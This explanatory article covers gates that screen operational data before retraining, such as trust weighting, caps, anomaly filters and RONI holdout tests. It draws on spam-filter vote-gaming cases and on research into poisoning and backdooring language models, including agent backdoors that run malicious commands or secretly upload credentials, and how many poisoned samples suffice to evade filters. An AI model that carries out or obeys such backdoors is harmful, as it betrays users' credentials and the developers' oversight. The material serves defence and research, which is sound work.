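# Quarantine and ingestion gates for operational data before retraining

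## How data from use returns to training, and where it can be checked

Many AI systems are retrained on data from their own use. A spam filter retrains on the messages its users report, a malware detector on the files it collected last week, and a chatbot on the answers people marked as good or bad. Operational data is the data that a deployed system and its users produce, such as inputs, votes, corrections, reports and logs. Developers want it because it is recent and directly shows what the system gets wrong.

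Anyone who can use the product can also produce the data. Poisoning means supplying training data to change how the trained model behaves. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

Developers can put checks between collection and training. A gate is a check that operational data, or a model trained on it, must pass before going further. A quarantine is a separate store that holds new data, which no training run can use until somebody releases it.

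### From one vote to the next model

Anthropic says in its privacy documentation that when a user presses thumbs-down under an answer from its chatbot, Claude, it stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may then train models on it.

Engineers, or rules they have written, then choose a batch, the set of stored operational data proposed for one retraining run. Training on the batch produces a candidate model. The developer evaluates the candidate and releases it if it does well enough. Users then start voting on the released model's answers.

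Different people can interfere at each step. Anyone with an account can interfere during collection, and staff or intruders who can write to the database can do so in storage. At selection, whoever sets the rules or labels the data by hand can affect what is chosen. At the training step, an attacker might control the model's parameters or the source code, including third-party libraries. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists both among attackers' possible capabilities. Somebody with access to the evaluation could alter the tests. At release, an intruder could swap the approved model for a poisoned one. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes countering this risk with signed checkpoints and checksums of the model's weights.

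Gates on operational data mostly guard against outsiders, who act when the data is collected, while access controls and code review are the usual defence against insiders. *AI Integrity* points out that outsiders could gradually shift a model's behaviour by gaming feedback, without breaking into the developer's machines.

Outsiders control their own inputs and sometimes the labels. For example, a chatbot user's vote is a label, and the user can ask for particular wording and then upvote it, as in one experiment on chatbot votes. In other systems the developer assigns the labels, and whether those labels are correct can determine whether a poisoning attack works. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated a malware detector that retrains on incoming files, and fed it malicious programs altered to look harmless. Detection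 suffered when the pipeline labelled those files harmless, but performance stayed stable when it labelled them correctly.

Outsiders usually cannot alter the honest data or see how much of it there is, so they can choose how many poisoned items to send but not the poisoning rate, which is the poisoned share of the training data.

### What attackers want from the model

Some poisoning makes a model worse, which NIST calls an attack on availability. Lecture slides from Northeastern University give an example from spam filtering, in which the attacker sends spam that contains every word in the dictionary. The filter learns from it that ordinary words are signs of spam and begins to block legitimate mail.

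Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify a few chosen inputs without affecting the rest. In an example from the same slides, an attacker who roughly knows what a particular legitimate email will look like sends spam with a similar structure. After training on that spam, the filter blocks the legitimate email.

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger is present. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) traces the first demonstration in deep neural networks to an image classifier. The attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures and gave those pictures the wrong label. A model trained this way reads plain stop signs correctly but misreads those with a sticker.

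Backdoors normally require the attacker to act twice, as NIST notes, because the trigger must appear in the training data and again in the input after release. But the attacker can sometimes skip the second step. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in AI agents that run commands on a computer. One of their triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so the victim's own request can supply it on a machine with such paths.

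### The six gates

A contributor is the account, device or organisation from which an item of data comes. Fake accounts, which research papers call Sybils, are accounts that one party runs to look like many contributors. Both matter because some gates in the table check the contributor, while others check the data or the model.

| Gate | How it works | What it judges | Place on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
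| Trust weighting | Each contributor has a trust weight, a number based on its record that sets how much its data counts | Contributor | Selection |
| Contribution cap | No contributor can add more than a fixed amount to a batch or within a period | Contributor | Collection or selection |
| Anomaly filter | A rule or model removes data unlike the data already trusted | Item | Quarantine, before selection |
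| Delayed inclusion | Data stays in quarantine for a fixed time before anyone may use it | Nothing by itself; it gives other evidence time to appear | Storage |
| Human review | People read the data or the candidate model's answers, and can stop either | Item or candidate model | Selection or evaluation |
| Holdout replay | Engineers train a candidate model with the new data and compare it with the old model on trusted data kept out of training | Candidate model | Evaluation |

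Several of these measures are old advice. Bursztein recommended limiting how many examples each user can contribute, giving a user's reports less weight as that user reports more, comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring a classifier to get a "golden dataset" right before launch. Every gate decision belongs in a change record, the controlled document of what changed in a system and who approved it.

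Gates that judge contributors can detect patterns that no single item would reveal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a travel agent that learns from ratings which flight providers users prefer. A sudden 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool, all from one region or one range of network addresses, looks suspicious even though each rating looks normal on its own. These gates require a record of who sent each item, so a developer that strips user IDs from feedback must either run the gates first or replace the IDs with pseudonyms. The gates also give attackers a reason to open fake accounts. Bursztein blames the wide use of rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and IP addresses.

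An anomaly filter can work without knowing who supplied the data, but it depends on the poison looking different from honest data, which it may not. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a poison that survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. Knowing exactly how the attacker made the poison did not help to filter it out. The researchers suggest auditing the trained model as well.

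Testing the candidate model can catch harm from any source, but only if the test includes the inputs that the attack affects. For a backdoor, it usually won't. The largest poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean one, so they would have passed a holdout replay on ordinary test data. A holdout replay is much more likely to catch the dictionary attack, whose whole purpose is to disrupt ordinary mail.

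### Measuring what a gate does

One measure of a gate is the share of poisoned data it removes. Another is the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model does what the attacker wanted on the targeted inputs, measured with and without the gate. The false rejection rate is the share of legitimate data the gate rejects. A gate may also leave an attack possible but increase the resources it requires, so that increase should be measured too.

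In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) poisoned a system that recognises short spoken commands by adding a quiet clap to 5,407 training clips of miscellaneous words and relabelling them "left". They then compared filters for removing the poisoned clips. Their own filter groups similar clips without looking at the labels, then discards any clip whose label is in the minority in its group. A refined version repeats the grouping after a first clean-up. The counts of poisoned clips left after filtering are calculated from the paper's percentages.

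| Filter | Poison removed | Poisoned clips left | Attack success rate | Honest clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 99.75% | 0% |
| Random removal | 29.78% | about 3,800 | 99.51% | 30.04% |
| Spectral signatures (an earlier method) | 70.27% | about 1,600 | 99.51% | 43.29% |
| Grouping | 99.57% | about 23 | 1.72% | 7.42% |
| Grouping, refined | 99.72% | about 15 | 0.25% | 5.50% |

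The earlier method removed 70% of the poisoned data and 43% of the clean data, but barely reduced the attack's success rate. That rate fell sharply only when about two dozen poisoned clips remained.

Even the best filter's figures hold only for the attack it was tested against. When Thebaud and colleagues raised the clap from 10% to 50% of its volume, the refined filter removed only 0.02% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The filter also rejected 5.83% of the honest clips. It rejected 5.45% of a training set with no poison, so the developer loses honest clips in every run, whether or not there is an attack.

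A filter can reach any removal rate by discarding enough data, so *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of filters for poisoned multimodal data, reports both how much poison its filter caught and how much clean data it rejected. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and rejected an average of 5.4% of the clean data. The filter that Dolejš and colleagues put in front of their malware detector caught 95.6% of the poisoned files but rejected 15.5% of the clean ones, which is a lot of clean data to lose or send to human analysts.

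Another problem is that the 95.6% removal rate applies to the most heavily altered files, which did little damage. Without the filter, they lowered the share of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 93.1%. Files with only two small insertions lowered it to 86.0%, even though they made up less of the training data (2.85% against 6.73%). The removal rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would catch the less conspicuous poison that a careful attacker would send.

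### How little poison is enough

If an attacker sends 1,000 poisoned items and a gate removes 90% of them, 100 remain. The gate has succeeded only if the attack needs more than 100. Researchers long assumed that an attack needs to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which would mean that adding enough clean data could make the remaining poisoned items ineffective.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this on large language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained the opening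 of a real text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also trained some models on half or double the usual amount of data, and ran each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed at every model size, and attacks with 250 worked at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not prevent the attack.

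Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gave the same pattern with smaller numbers. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to the results, with *n* for the size of the training set and *β* for the number of poisoned examples:

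attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

By this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same 80% success on a training set one hundred times larger. The formula's exact form deserves little weight because, as they warn, other equations could fit the data over the same range.

So the 100 items that got through the gate would have been too few for the gibberish backdoor but enough for the German one. The number of items needed for a given backdoor also varies. In the GPT-3.5 runs, it ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, a training setting the developer chooses.

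Harder behaviours seem to need more. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a backdoor that makes an agent secretly upload the user's credentials. The count mattered there too, and the share did not, but nothing worked below 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Near the threshold luck took over: four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. (The attacker in this study is the model's publisher, who controls all the training data, so it bears on the threshold and hardly at all on what an outsider could do.)

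In one series of runs, Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned documents from 0.1% of the training text to 0.0005%, or from roughly 500,000 documents to 2,500. The share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. A filter that removed 199 of every 200 poisoned documents at random would have had about the same effect, greatly reducing the attack's success without eliminating it. The training set stayed the same size, so these runs cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

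None of these experiments used feedback from users. Souly and colleagues studied training corpora and fine-tuning sets, where each poisoned item is a complete text chosen by the attacker. A vote contains much less information, since it only records approval or disapproval of an answer the model wrote, and there is no reason to think that 250 votes would have the same effect as 250 documents. Later training on honest data can also weaken a backdoor. When the poison came first in fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their material into the training set, rather than the number of documents they need.

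Gates can make poisoning harder, and a rough calculation shows how they combine. If an attack needs *K* poisoned items to reach training, a filter removes a fraction *r* of the poison at random, and a cap allows *c* items per account, the attacker needs *K* / (*c*(1 − *r*)) accounts. For 250 surviving items and a cap of 10, that is 25 accounts with no filter and 250 with a filter that removes 90%. This calculation overstates the filter's benefit, because real filters do not remove poison at random. If an attacker finds a kind of poison that the filter rarely catches, *r* is close to zero and the attack again needs only about 25 accounts.

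## Fake votes at Hotmail and Yahoo: weighting sources by trust

An attack that needs 25 or 250 accounts is only as hard as getting those accounts. In 2010 a supplier sold accounts at Hotmail, Microsoft's free web mail service, for as little as $15 per thousand. Another business solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep software from signing up, for as little as $2 per thousand. Claburn (2010) reports both prices in *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again*, about a lawsuit over votes that spammers cast on their own spam.

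### Millions of accounts at Hotmail

Microsoft filed the suit in Seattle in June 2010 against Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several other people and companies. It had sued Mizhen before, in 2003. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), he settled that case by agreeing to pay $2 million and to stop sending spam to Hotmail users.

Hotmail's filter learned from users, who could click "This is spam" on spam in the inbox and "Not spam" on legitimate mail in the junk folder. Microsoft (2010) explained on its developer blog that the filter needed many clicks before it reclassified a message. Spammers therefore sent their mail to accounts they controlled, where hired workers opened the junk folders and clicked "Not spam". Once enough votes had cleared the message, the spammers could send it to everybody else. Scarrow, who ran safety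 services at Microsoft, put the number of accounts in the millions in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, and believed this was one of the largest spam attacks Hotmail had ever faced.

The fake votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as its filter. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* says the accounts moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders. An associate of Mizhen then contacted Microsoft and used the statistics to argue that the mail could not be spam because so many users were marking it as legitimate, and the staff unblocked it.

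Microsoft also ran free services that gave bulk senders data on how Hotmail users treated their mail, and its complaint alleged that the defendants had enrolled in them under false pretences. An attacker with that data can see whether the fake votes are working and buy more accounts if they are not. All of this is Microsoft's account from when it filed the suit. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment.

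The campaigns against Gmail's filter in the winter of 2017–18 used the same tactic. Bursztein attributes such campaigns to some of the most advanced spammer groups and says Google saw them regularly, but he doesn't say how much any of them shifted the filter. He also describes the reverse attack, in which people use feedback to get legitimate content punished. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app to lower its app store rankings. He advises checking whether feedback is authentic, and combining it with other signals, before acting on it.

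### From a record to a weight

Trust weighting is a way to make that assessment. It gives more weight to contributors who have been right before, and it takes three steps.

The provider first scores voters on messages whose correct label it already knows. Mail that arrives at a decoy address, which no person has ever used, is almost certainly spam, so anyone who marks a copy of it "not spam" has voted wrongly. Messages that staff have labelled by hand can also be used as test items. Voters must not be able to recognise the test items, or attackers will answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

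The provider then turns each record into a trust weight. A simple formula, with *c* for a contributor's correct votes and *n* for all its scored votes, is:

*w* = (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 10)

A new account has no record, so its weight is 1/10, or 0.1. An account with 80 scored votes, all of them correct, has a weight of 81/90, or 0.9. The provider chooses the 1 and the 10. Doubling both would keep the starting weight at 0.1 but make it rise more slowly with correct votes.

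Last comes the weighted vote. Let *v* be 1 for a contributor who votes "not spam" and 0 for one who votes "spam". Adding up over everyone who voted on the message:

support for "not spam" = Σ*wv* / Σ*w*

The message enters the training data as legitimate only if the support exceeds one half.

Suppose a spammer's message reaches 200 established users, each with a weight of 0.9, who all vote "spam". The spammer's 1,000 fake accounts all vote "not spam". The outcome depends on what those accounts did beforehand.

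| The 1,000 fake accounts | Weight of each | Their total | Total of the 200 established users | Support for "not spam" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting, every vote counts as 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 83.3% |
| New accounts | 0.1 | 100 | 180 | 35.7% |
| One correct scored vote each | 0.18 | 182 | 180 | 50.3% |
| 80 correct scored votes each | 0.9 | 900 | 180 | 83.3% |

With these weights, the established users outvote the new accounts by 180 to 100. But the spammer could buy another 801 accounts, for about $12 at the 2010 price, and win by 180.1 to 180 without earning any trust. The spammer would also win if each of the original 1,000 accounts cast a single honest vote.

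Once each fake account has cast 80 honest votes, it carries as much weight as a real user, and the result is the same as with no weighting. That takes 80,000 scored votes in total. The Hotmail accounts allegedly moved up to 200,000 messages in a day, so a determined spammer could easily cast enough votes, even if the provider scores only some of them.

The formula is also slow to react when a trusted account starts voting wrongly. An account with 80 correct votes has a weight of 0.90. One wrong vote lowers it to 0.89, and ten lower it only to 0.81. A better scheme would start new accounts at zero and reduce trust faster than it adds it.

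### A reputation system for people who report spam

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that does both. Kołcz worked at Microsoft Live Labs, and the paper appeared about a year and a half before the Hotmail suit. The system gives near-identical messages the same fingerprint. When users report a message as spam, it adds up the trust scores of the reporters who score above a threshold. If the sum passes a second threshold, the system treats every message with that fingerprint as spam. It filters mail directly and doesn't retrain a model, but a developer could use the same sum to label training data.

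Trust runs from 0 to 1, and a new user has none. With *t* for a user's present trust, the two updates are:

after a reward: *t* + *α*(1 − *t*)

after a penalty: *t* − *βt*

Users earn a reward when they are among the first to report a message that the trusted group later identifies as spam, but they can earn only one per period, such as a day. They receive a penalty every time they vote "not spam" on a message the group has already identified as spam, with no limit on the number of penalties.

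After *n* rewards and no penalties, a new user's trust is 1 − (1 − *α*)^*n*. If *α* is 0.1 and the threshold for joining the trusted group is 0.9, joining takes at least 22 days. If *β* is 0.9, one wrong vote cuts the user's trust from 0.9 to 0.09, and the user needs 21 more rewarded days to rejoin the group.

This system has no items with known answers. A report counts as correct when enough trusted users agree with it, so the choice of the first trusted users is important. Spammers can exploit this rule because they know before anyone else when their own campaigns will start, so their accounts can report those campaigns first and collect the reward. Zheleva and colleagues suggest rewarding a random subset of the early reporters, but in their own tests on real reports they used the simpler rule of rewarding whoever reported first.

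The Hotmail scheme would have achieved little against this design, because a "not spam" vote can only lower the voter's own trust and can never clear a message. This also means that honest users cannot clear legitimate mail that the filter has wrongly put in the junk folder. Such corrections are rare. The provider that supplied the paper's data received about 30,000 "not spam" votes a day, compared with 1.5 million spam reports.

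#### What it caught

Zheleva and colleagues tested the system offline on 30 days of spam reports from that provider, all about messages that had got past its existing filter. They picked initial groups of users with clean records and simulated the system for up to 20 days, letting users who agreed with a group join it. One group grew from 2,089 users to 2,558. On average, a single group reported 13% of the spam campaigns that the filter had missed.

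Merging the groups from 20 different days gave 34,803 trusted users, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts. Together, they reported 43.8% of the missed campaigns. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that one trusted report is enough to classify a message as spam. Coverage fell significantly when the system required more than one report, which the researchers consider the realistic setting. The trust updates added little, and most of the benefit came from initially choosing users with good records, since the same groups had covered 40.8% before any new members joined.

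Trusted users also reported spam faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving it, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. Speed matters because a spam campaign does most of its damage before the filter reacts.

The data included no labelled legitimate mail, so the researchers could not measure how often trusted users would have blocked mail that people wanted. Nobody was attacking the system, and it penalised few users.

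#### What happened under attack

The simulation used to study attackers had 1,000 users, 15% of them hostile. Hostile users were more active than honest ones and made up half of each day's reporters. They reported spam correctly 30% of the time, to build up trust, and voted "not spam" on it the other 70%. Honest users were right 80% of the time. The trust threshold was 0.9.

| Gain per reward (*α*) | Loss per wrong vote (*β*) | Hostile share of the trusted group | Honest users who became trusted |
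|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 8% | 96% |

Accounts gained trust slowly and lost a lot of it for mistakes, which kept out every hostile account. The same rule had the equivalent of a 22% false rejection rate, because honest users sometimes make mistakes too.

Patient attackers, whose accounts reported spam correctly every time, did better and joined the trusted group even under the strictest setting. They made up less than 20% of that group when they held 15% of all accounts. Zheleva and colleagues conclude that attackers can do only limited damage unless they control a majority of the provider's accounts.

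That conclusion looks too optimistic, because an attacker does not need a majority to affect one message. In the test on real reports, the total trust needed to mark a message as spam was 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 for the merged group. The researchers' formula divides this total by the minimum trust of 0.3, so about 230 barely trusted accounts could get a legitimate newsletter blocked once they had subscribed to it. Subscribers who then voted "not spam" would lose trust even though they were right. The researchers recognise this second harm and suggest limiting how long the system can penalise people after it has identified a message as spam.

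Newsletters are also a weak point because many people regard bulk mail as spam even when it follows the law and lets them unsubscribe, while others want it. A system that measures trust by agreement will trust the smaller group less, even though neither group is lying.

#### Honest newcomers

In this system, a new user's spam reports carry no weight until the user has built up rewards, even if the reports are accurate. In the formula with the 0.1 starting weight, they carry a ninth of the weight of an established user's. On the first day, an honest newcomer has no record to distinguish them from a fake account. If a service opens in a new country, nearly everyone who receives the local spam will be new, so reports from the people best placed to label it will carry the least weight.

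A fixed list of trusted users does not avoid the problem. Zheleva and colleagues followed 2,715 reliable users for a month and found that few of them reported on most days, and that the group's share of all reports tended to decline. The list needs new members to stay useful, but any rule that admits honest newcomers will also admit attackers who behave like them for long enough. A provider can lengthen the wait or tie accounts to a phone number or a payment. Either measure makes fake accounts harder to establish but also puts off some real people.

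When the data comes from a few large organisations rather than millions of users, a developer can also judge each source by training the model with and without its data, which is a form of holdout replay.

### Hijacked accounts at a web mail provider

Attackers can skip the waiting period by stealing accounts that have already completed it. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider (apparently Yahoo, where Dasgupta worked). Spammers had taken over large numbers of users' accounts and were using bots to send spam from them and to vote "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. This vote gaming attack, as the researchers called it, made the filter treat spam as legitimate mail and let the addresses that sent it keep sending for longer.

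Hijacked accounts are a serious problem for trust weighting because an account keeps its weight when somebody else takes it over. In the earlier example, 201 hijacked accounts with a weight of 0.9 would outvote the 200 established users. The spammer would need no preparation, and the first sign of trouble might be the vote itself. Heavy penalties for wrong votes help afterwards if the system finds out which votes were wrong. If the hijacked accounts win, a system based on agreement may penalise the honest voters instead.

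Ramachandran and colleagues found that existing detection methods did not catch the voting accounts. This is probably in part because those methods looked for accounts that send spam, and an account that only clicks a button in its own junk folder sends nothing. Its votes may also look ordinary individually, since real users move messages out of the junk folder too.

The researchers responded with clustering, which groups accounts by how similarly they behave. Accounts controlled by one spammer have reason to vote on the same series of messages because they serve the same campaigns, while real users who have never met have little reason to do so.

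The method flagged 1.1 million accounts as possibly hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It was nearly ten times as effective as earlier clustering methods, which looked for bots that send spam from hijacked accounts. If the false positive rate means the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a provider with 100 million honest voters would flag 170,000 of them. That would be a lot of people to lock out of their mail, but little is lost if the provider only stops counting their votes, which they would never notice.

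Clustering and trust weights can also work together. Suppose clustering links 900 of the 1,000 fake accounts that have earned a weight of 0.9. If the provider counts the linked accounts as one contributor, the fakes' total falls from 900 to about 91, and the 200 established users outvote them again with 180. This works like the contribution cap but is stricter, because it limits what a whole group can add. The spammer can avoid it by making the accounts behave differently enough not to be linked, for example by having each one vote on only a few of his messages, but he then needs more accounts for the same number of votes.

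### Asking users chosen at random

Everything so far assumes that contributors decide when to vote and on which messages. That favours attackers, who can use all their accounts to vote on one message, while most honest users never vote. The provider can instead choose accounts at random and ask their owners to label a message from their own mail. Attackers then cannot decide which of their accounts take part.

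Suppose a spammer runs 2 million, or 1%, of a provider's 200 million accounts. If the provider polls 10,000 accounts, about 100 of them will be the spammer's. Under voluntary voting, the same spammer could cast nearly all the votes on his own campaign. Hijacked accounts also lose their advantage, because a poll weights every polled account equally, regardless of its history.

The result depends on how many people reply. If the spammer's 100 accounts all answer but only 5% of the other 9,900 do, the provider gets 100 fake answers and 495 honest ones. The spammer then supplies 17% of the answers with only 1% of the accounts. The fake answers still lose a majority vote, but 17% wrong labels is a lot to put into a training set.

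The provider also has to pick accounts first and then a message from each. If it picked a message first and then polled its recipients, the spammer could choose those recipients. The Hotmail scheme allegedly began that way, with spammers sending spam to their own accounts.

Polls are also slow and yield little data. The poll in this example produced 595 answers, while the provider in Zheleva and colleagues' study received 1.5 million spam reports every day. A campaign that reaches one user in 10,000 would on average reach only one of the polled accounts, whose owner would probably not reply or would label a different message. Volunteers' reports are much better at catching a new campaign within hours.

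A provider can use both, with the poll as a check on the volunteers. It can treat the labels that many randomly chosen users agree on as known answers and score everyone else against them. Contributors would then earn trust by agreeing with the random sample, and a spammer would need a large share of all accounts to distort the scores, whereas a few hundred trusted accounts might have been enough before.

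## The SpamBayes filter: testing new data on a held-back set

Trust weights help when contributors lie about labels, but they cannot stop an attacker whose labels are correct. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) ruined a spam filter with messages that any honest user would have correctly reported as spam.

The researchers attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the headers, and every attack message enters training with the label "spam". The attacker wants the filter to block legitimate mail so that people switch it off and then see the spam too.

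### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes counts how many spam and legitimate messages contain each word. Barreno (2008) gives the formulas in his doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*. Let *S* and *H* be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *s* and *h* the numbers of each that contain the word. The word's raw score is:

*p* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + *h*/*H*)

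The filter scores each word from 0 (found only in legitimate mail) to 1 (found only in spam). It then moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a word seen once or twice is weak evidence. To classify a new message, it ignores words scoring between 0.4 and 0.6, takes up to 150 of those with the most extreme scores, and uses a statistical test to combine their scores into one number. It labels messages scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

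An attacker can raise any word's score by sending spam that contains it. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the same words. The score of a common word in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. The score of a rare word in five legitimate messages and no spam rises from 0 to 0.95. Names and technical terms are mostly rare, so the words that best identified a message as legitimate can become the strongest evidence that it is spam.

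### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

For the dictionary attack, Nelson and colleagues filled each message with either a 98,568-word English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that included every possible word.

The tests covered poisoning rates of up to 10%, but 1% was enough to disrupt the filter. With 101 attack messages added to 10,000 ordinary ones, the attack using the Usenet word list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail as spam or unsure. The attack using an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. The ideal attack soon blocked all legitimate mail as the poisoning rate rose.

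At a poisoning rate of 2%, the Usenet messages contained 6.4 times as many words as the rest of the training set. A limit on message length would probably stop this crude version of the attack, although an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

The focused attack targets specific legitimate emails. For example, a contractor who wants to block a rival's bid sends spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its staff before the bid arrives. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages, a poisoning rate of about 6%, an attacker who guessed 30% of each target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

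The effect of smaller attacks is less certain. The paper reports that the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time with 100 attack messages, a rate of 2%, and half the words guessed. Barreno's thesis reports nearly 100% under the same conditions.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The researchers' main defence was Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which trains filters with and without a single new message and compares them on held-back data.

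RONI repeats this on several random samples. Let *T* be a small training sample, *V* a held-back sample, and *c*(*T*, *V*) the number of legitimate messages in *V* that a filter trained on *T* classifies correctly. For a new message *m*:

impact(*m*) = average of [*c*(*T* + *m*, *V*) − *c*(*T*, *V*)] over the samples

RONI rejects the message if the impact is below −*θ*, where *θ* is the largest loss the developer will accept.

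In this invented example, each held-back sample contains 25 legitimate messages, and the table shows how many the filter gets right.

| Sample | Without the new message | With a dictionary message | With ordinary spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| 2 | 23 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 19 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
| 5 | 22 | 17 | 20 |
| Average change | – | −7 | −2 |

If *θ* is 5.5, RONI rejects the dictionary message and keeps the ordinary spam.

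Nelson and colleagues used five samples, each with only 20 training messages and 50 held-back ones. One message can visibly change a filter trained on 20 others but would hardly affect one trained on 10,000. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correct classifications by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any threshold between those figures rejects all the attack messages and no ordinary spam. But they tested only 120 ordinary spam messages and no legitimate ones, so the results provide little evidence about the false rejection rate.

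A later, larger test filled that gap. It set the threshold based on how much known messages normally change the filter. RONI again rejected every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate mail and 3.1% of ordinary spam. The next table shows how much legitimate mail the filter classified correctly at a poisoning rate of 1%, using inboxes of about 1,000 messages. For the focused attack, the figures cover only the targeted emails.

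| Attack | Correct without RONI | Correct with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI restored almost all the accuracy lost to the dictionary attack, though accuracy on legitimate mail was two percentage points lower. The filter caught more spam afterwards (87%, up from 80%), apparently because some non-attack messages in the training data had been making it less accurate. The larger drawback was that training took about a hundred times as long. RONI could also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which are the examples most needed for training.

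### Why past mail misses a future target

RONI did badly against the focused attack. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all.

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attack message has almost no effect on words it does not contain. If no held-back message mentions the rival company or its products, the filter classifies the held-back mail just as well after training on the attack, and the damage appears only when the bid arrives. RONI detects the attack through everyday words such as "price" or "delivery", which the bid shares with other mail. That is probably why it caught more attack messages when the attacker guessed more words.

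Enlarging the held-back set only slowly improves the chance of detecting an attack that affects few messages. If an attack affects one legitimate message in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including an affected message. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 messages, and one extra mistake among 30,000 would not exceed any sensible threshold.

### Testing each source instead of each item

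A system that receives a million items a week cannot retrain for each one. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) grouped the data by source, such as device or account. For each group, they trained one model on all the new data and another on everything except that group. If the model without the group did better on a trusted test set, they removed the group. A batch from 12 devices therefore needs about 12 comparisons, however many readings each device sends. Grouping also makes poisoned data easier to detect, because 50 bad items together change a model more than one does.

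They tested this on simulated devices, some of which sent only poison and the rest only honest data. The table gives the final model's accuracy when each device sent 50 readings. With two classes, 50% is no better than guessing.

| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Testing by source | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
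| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

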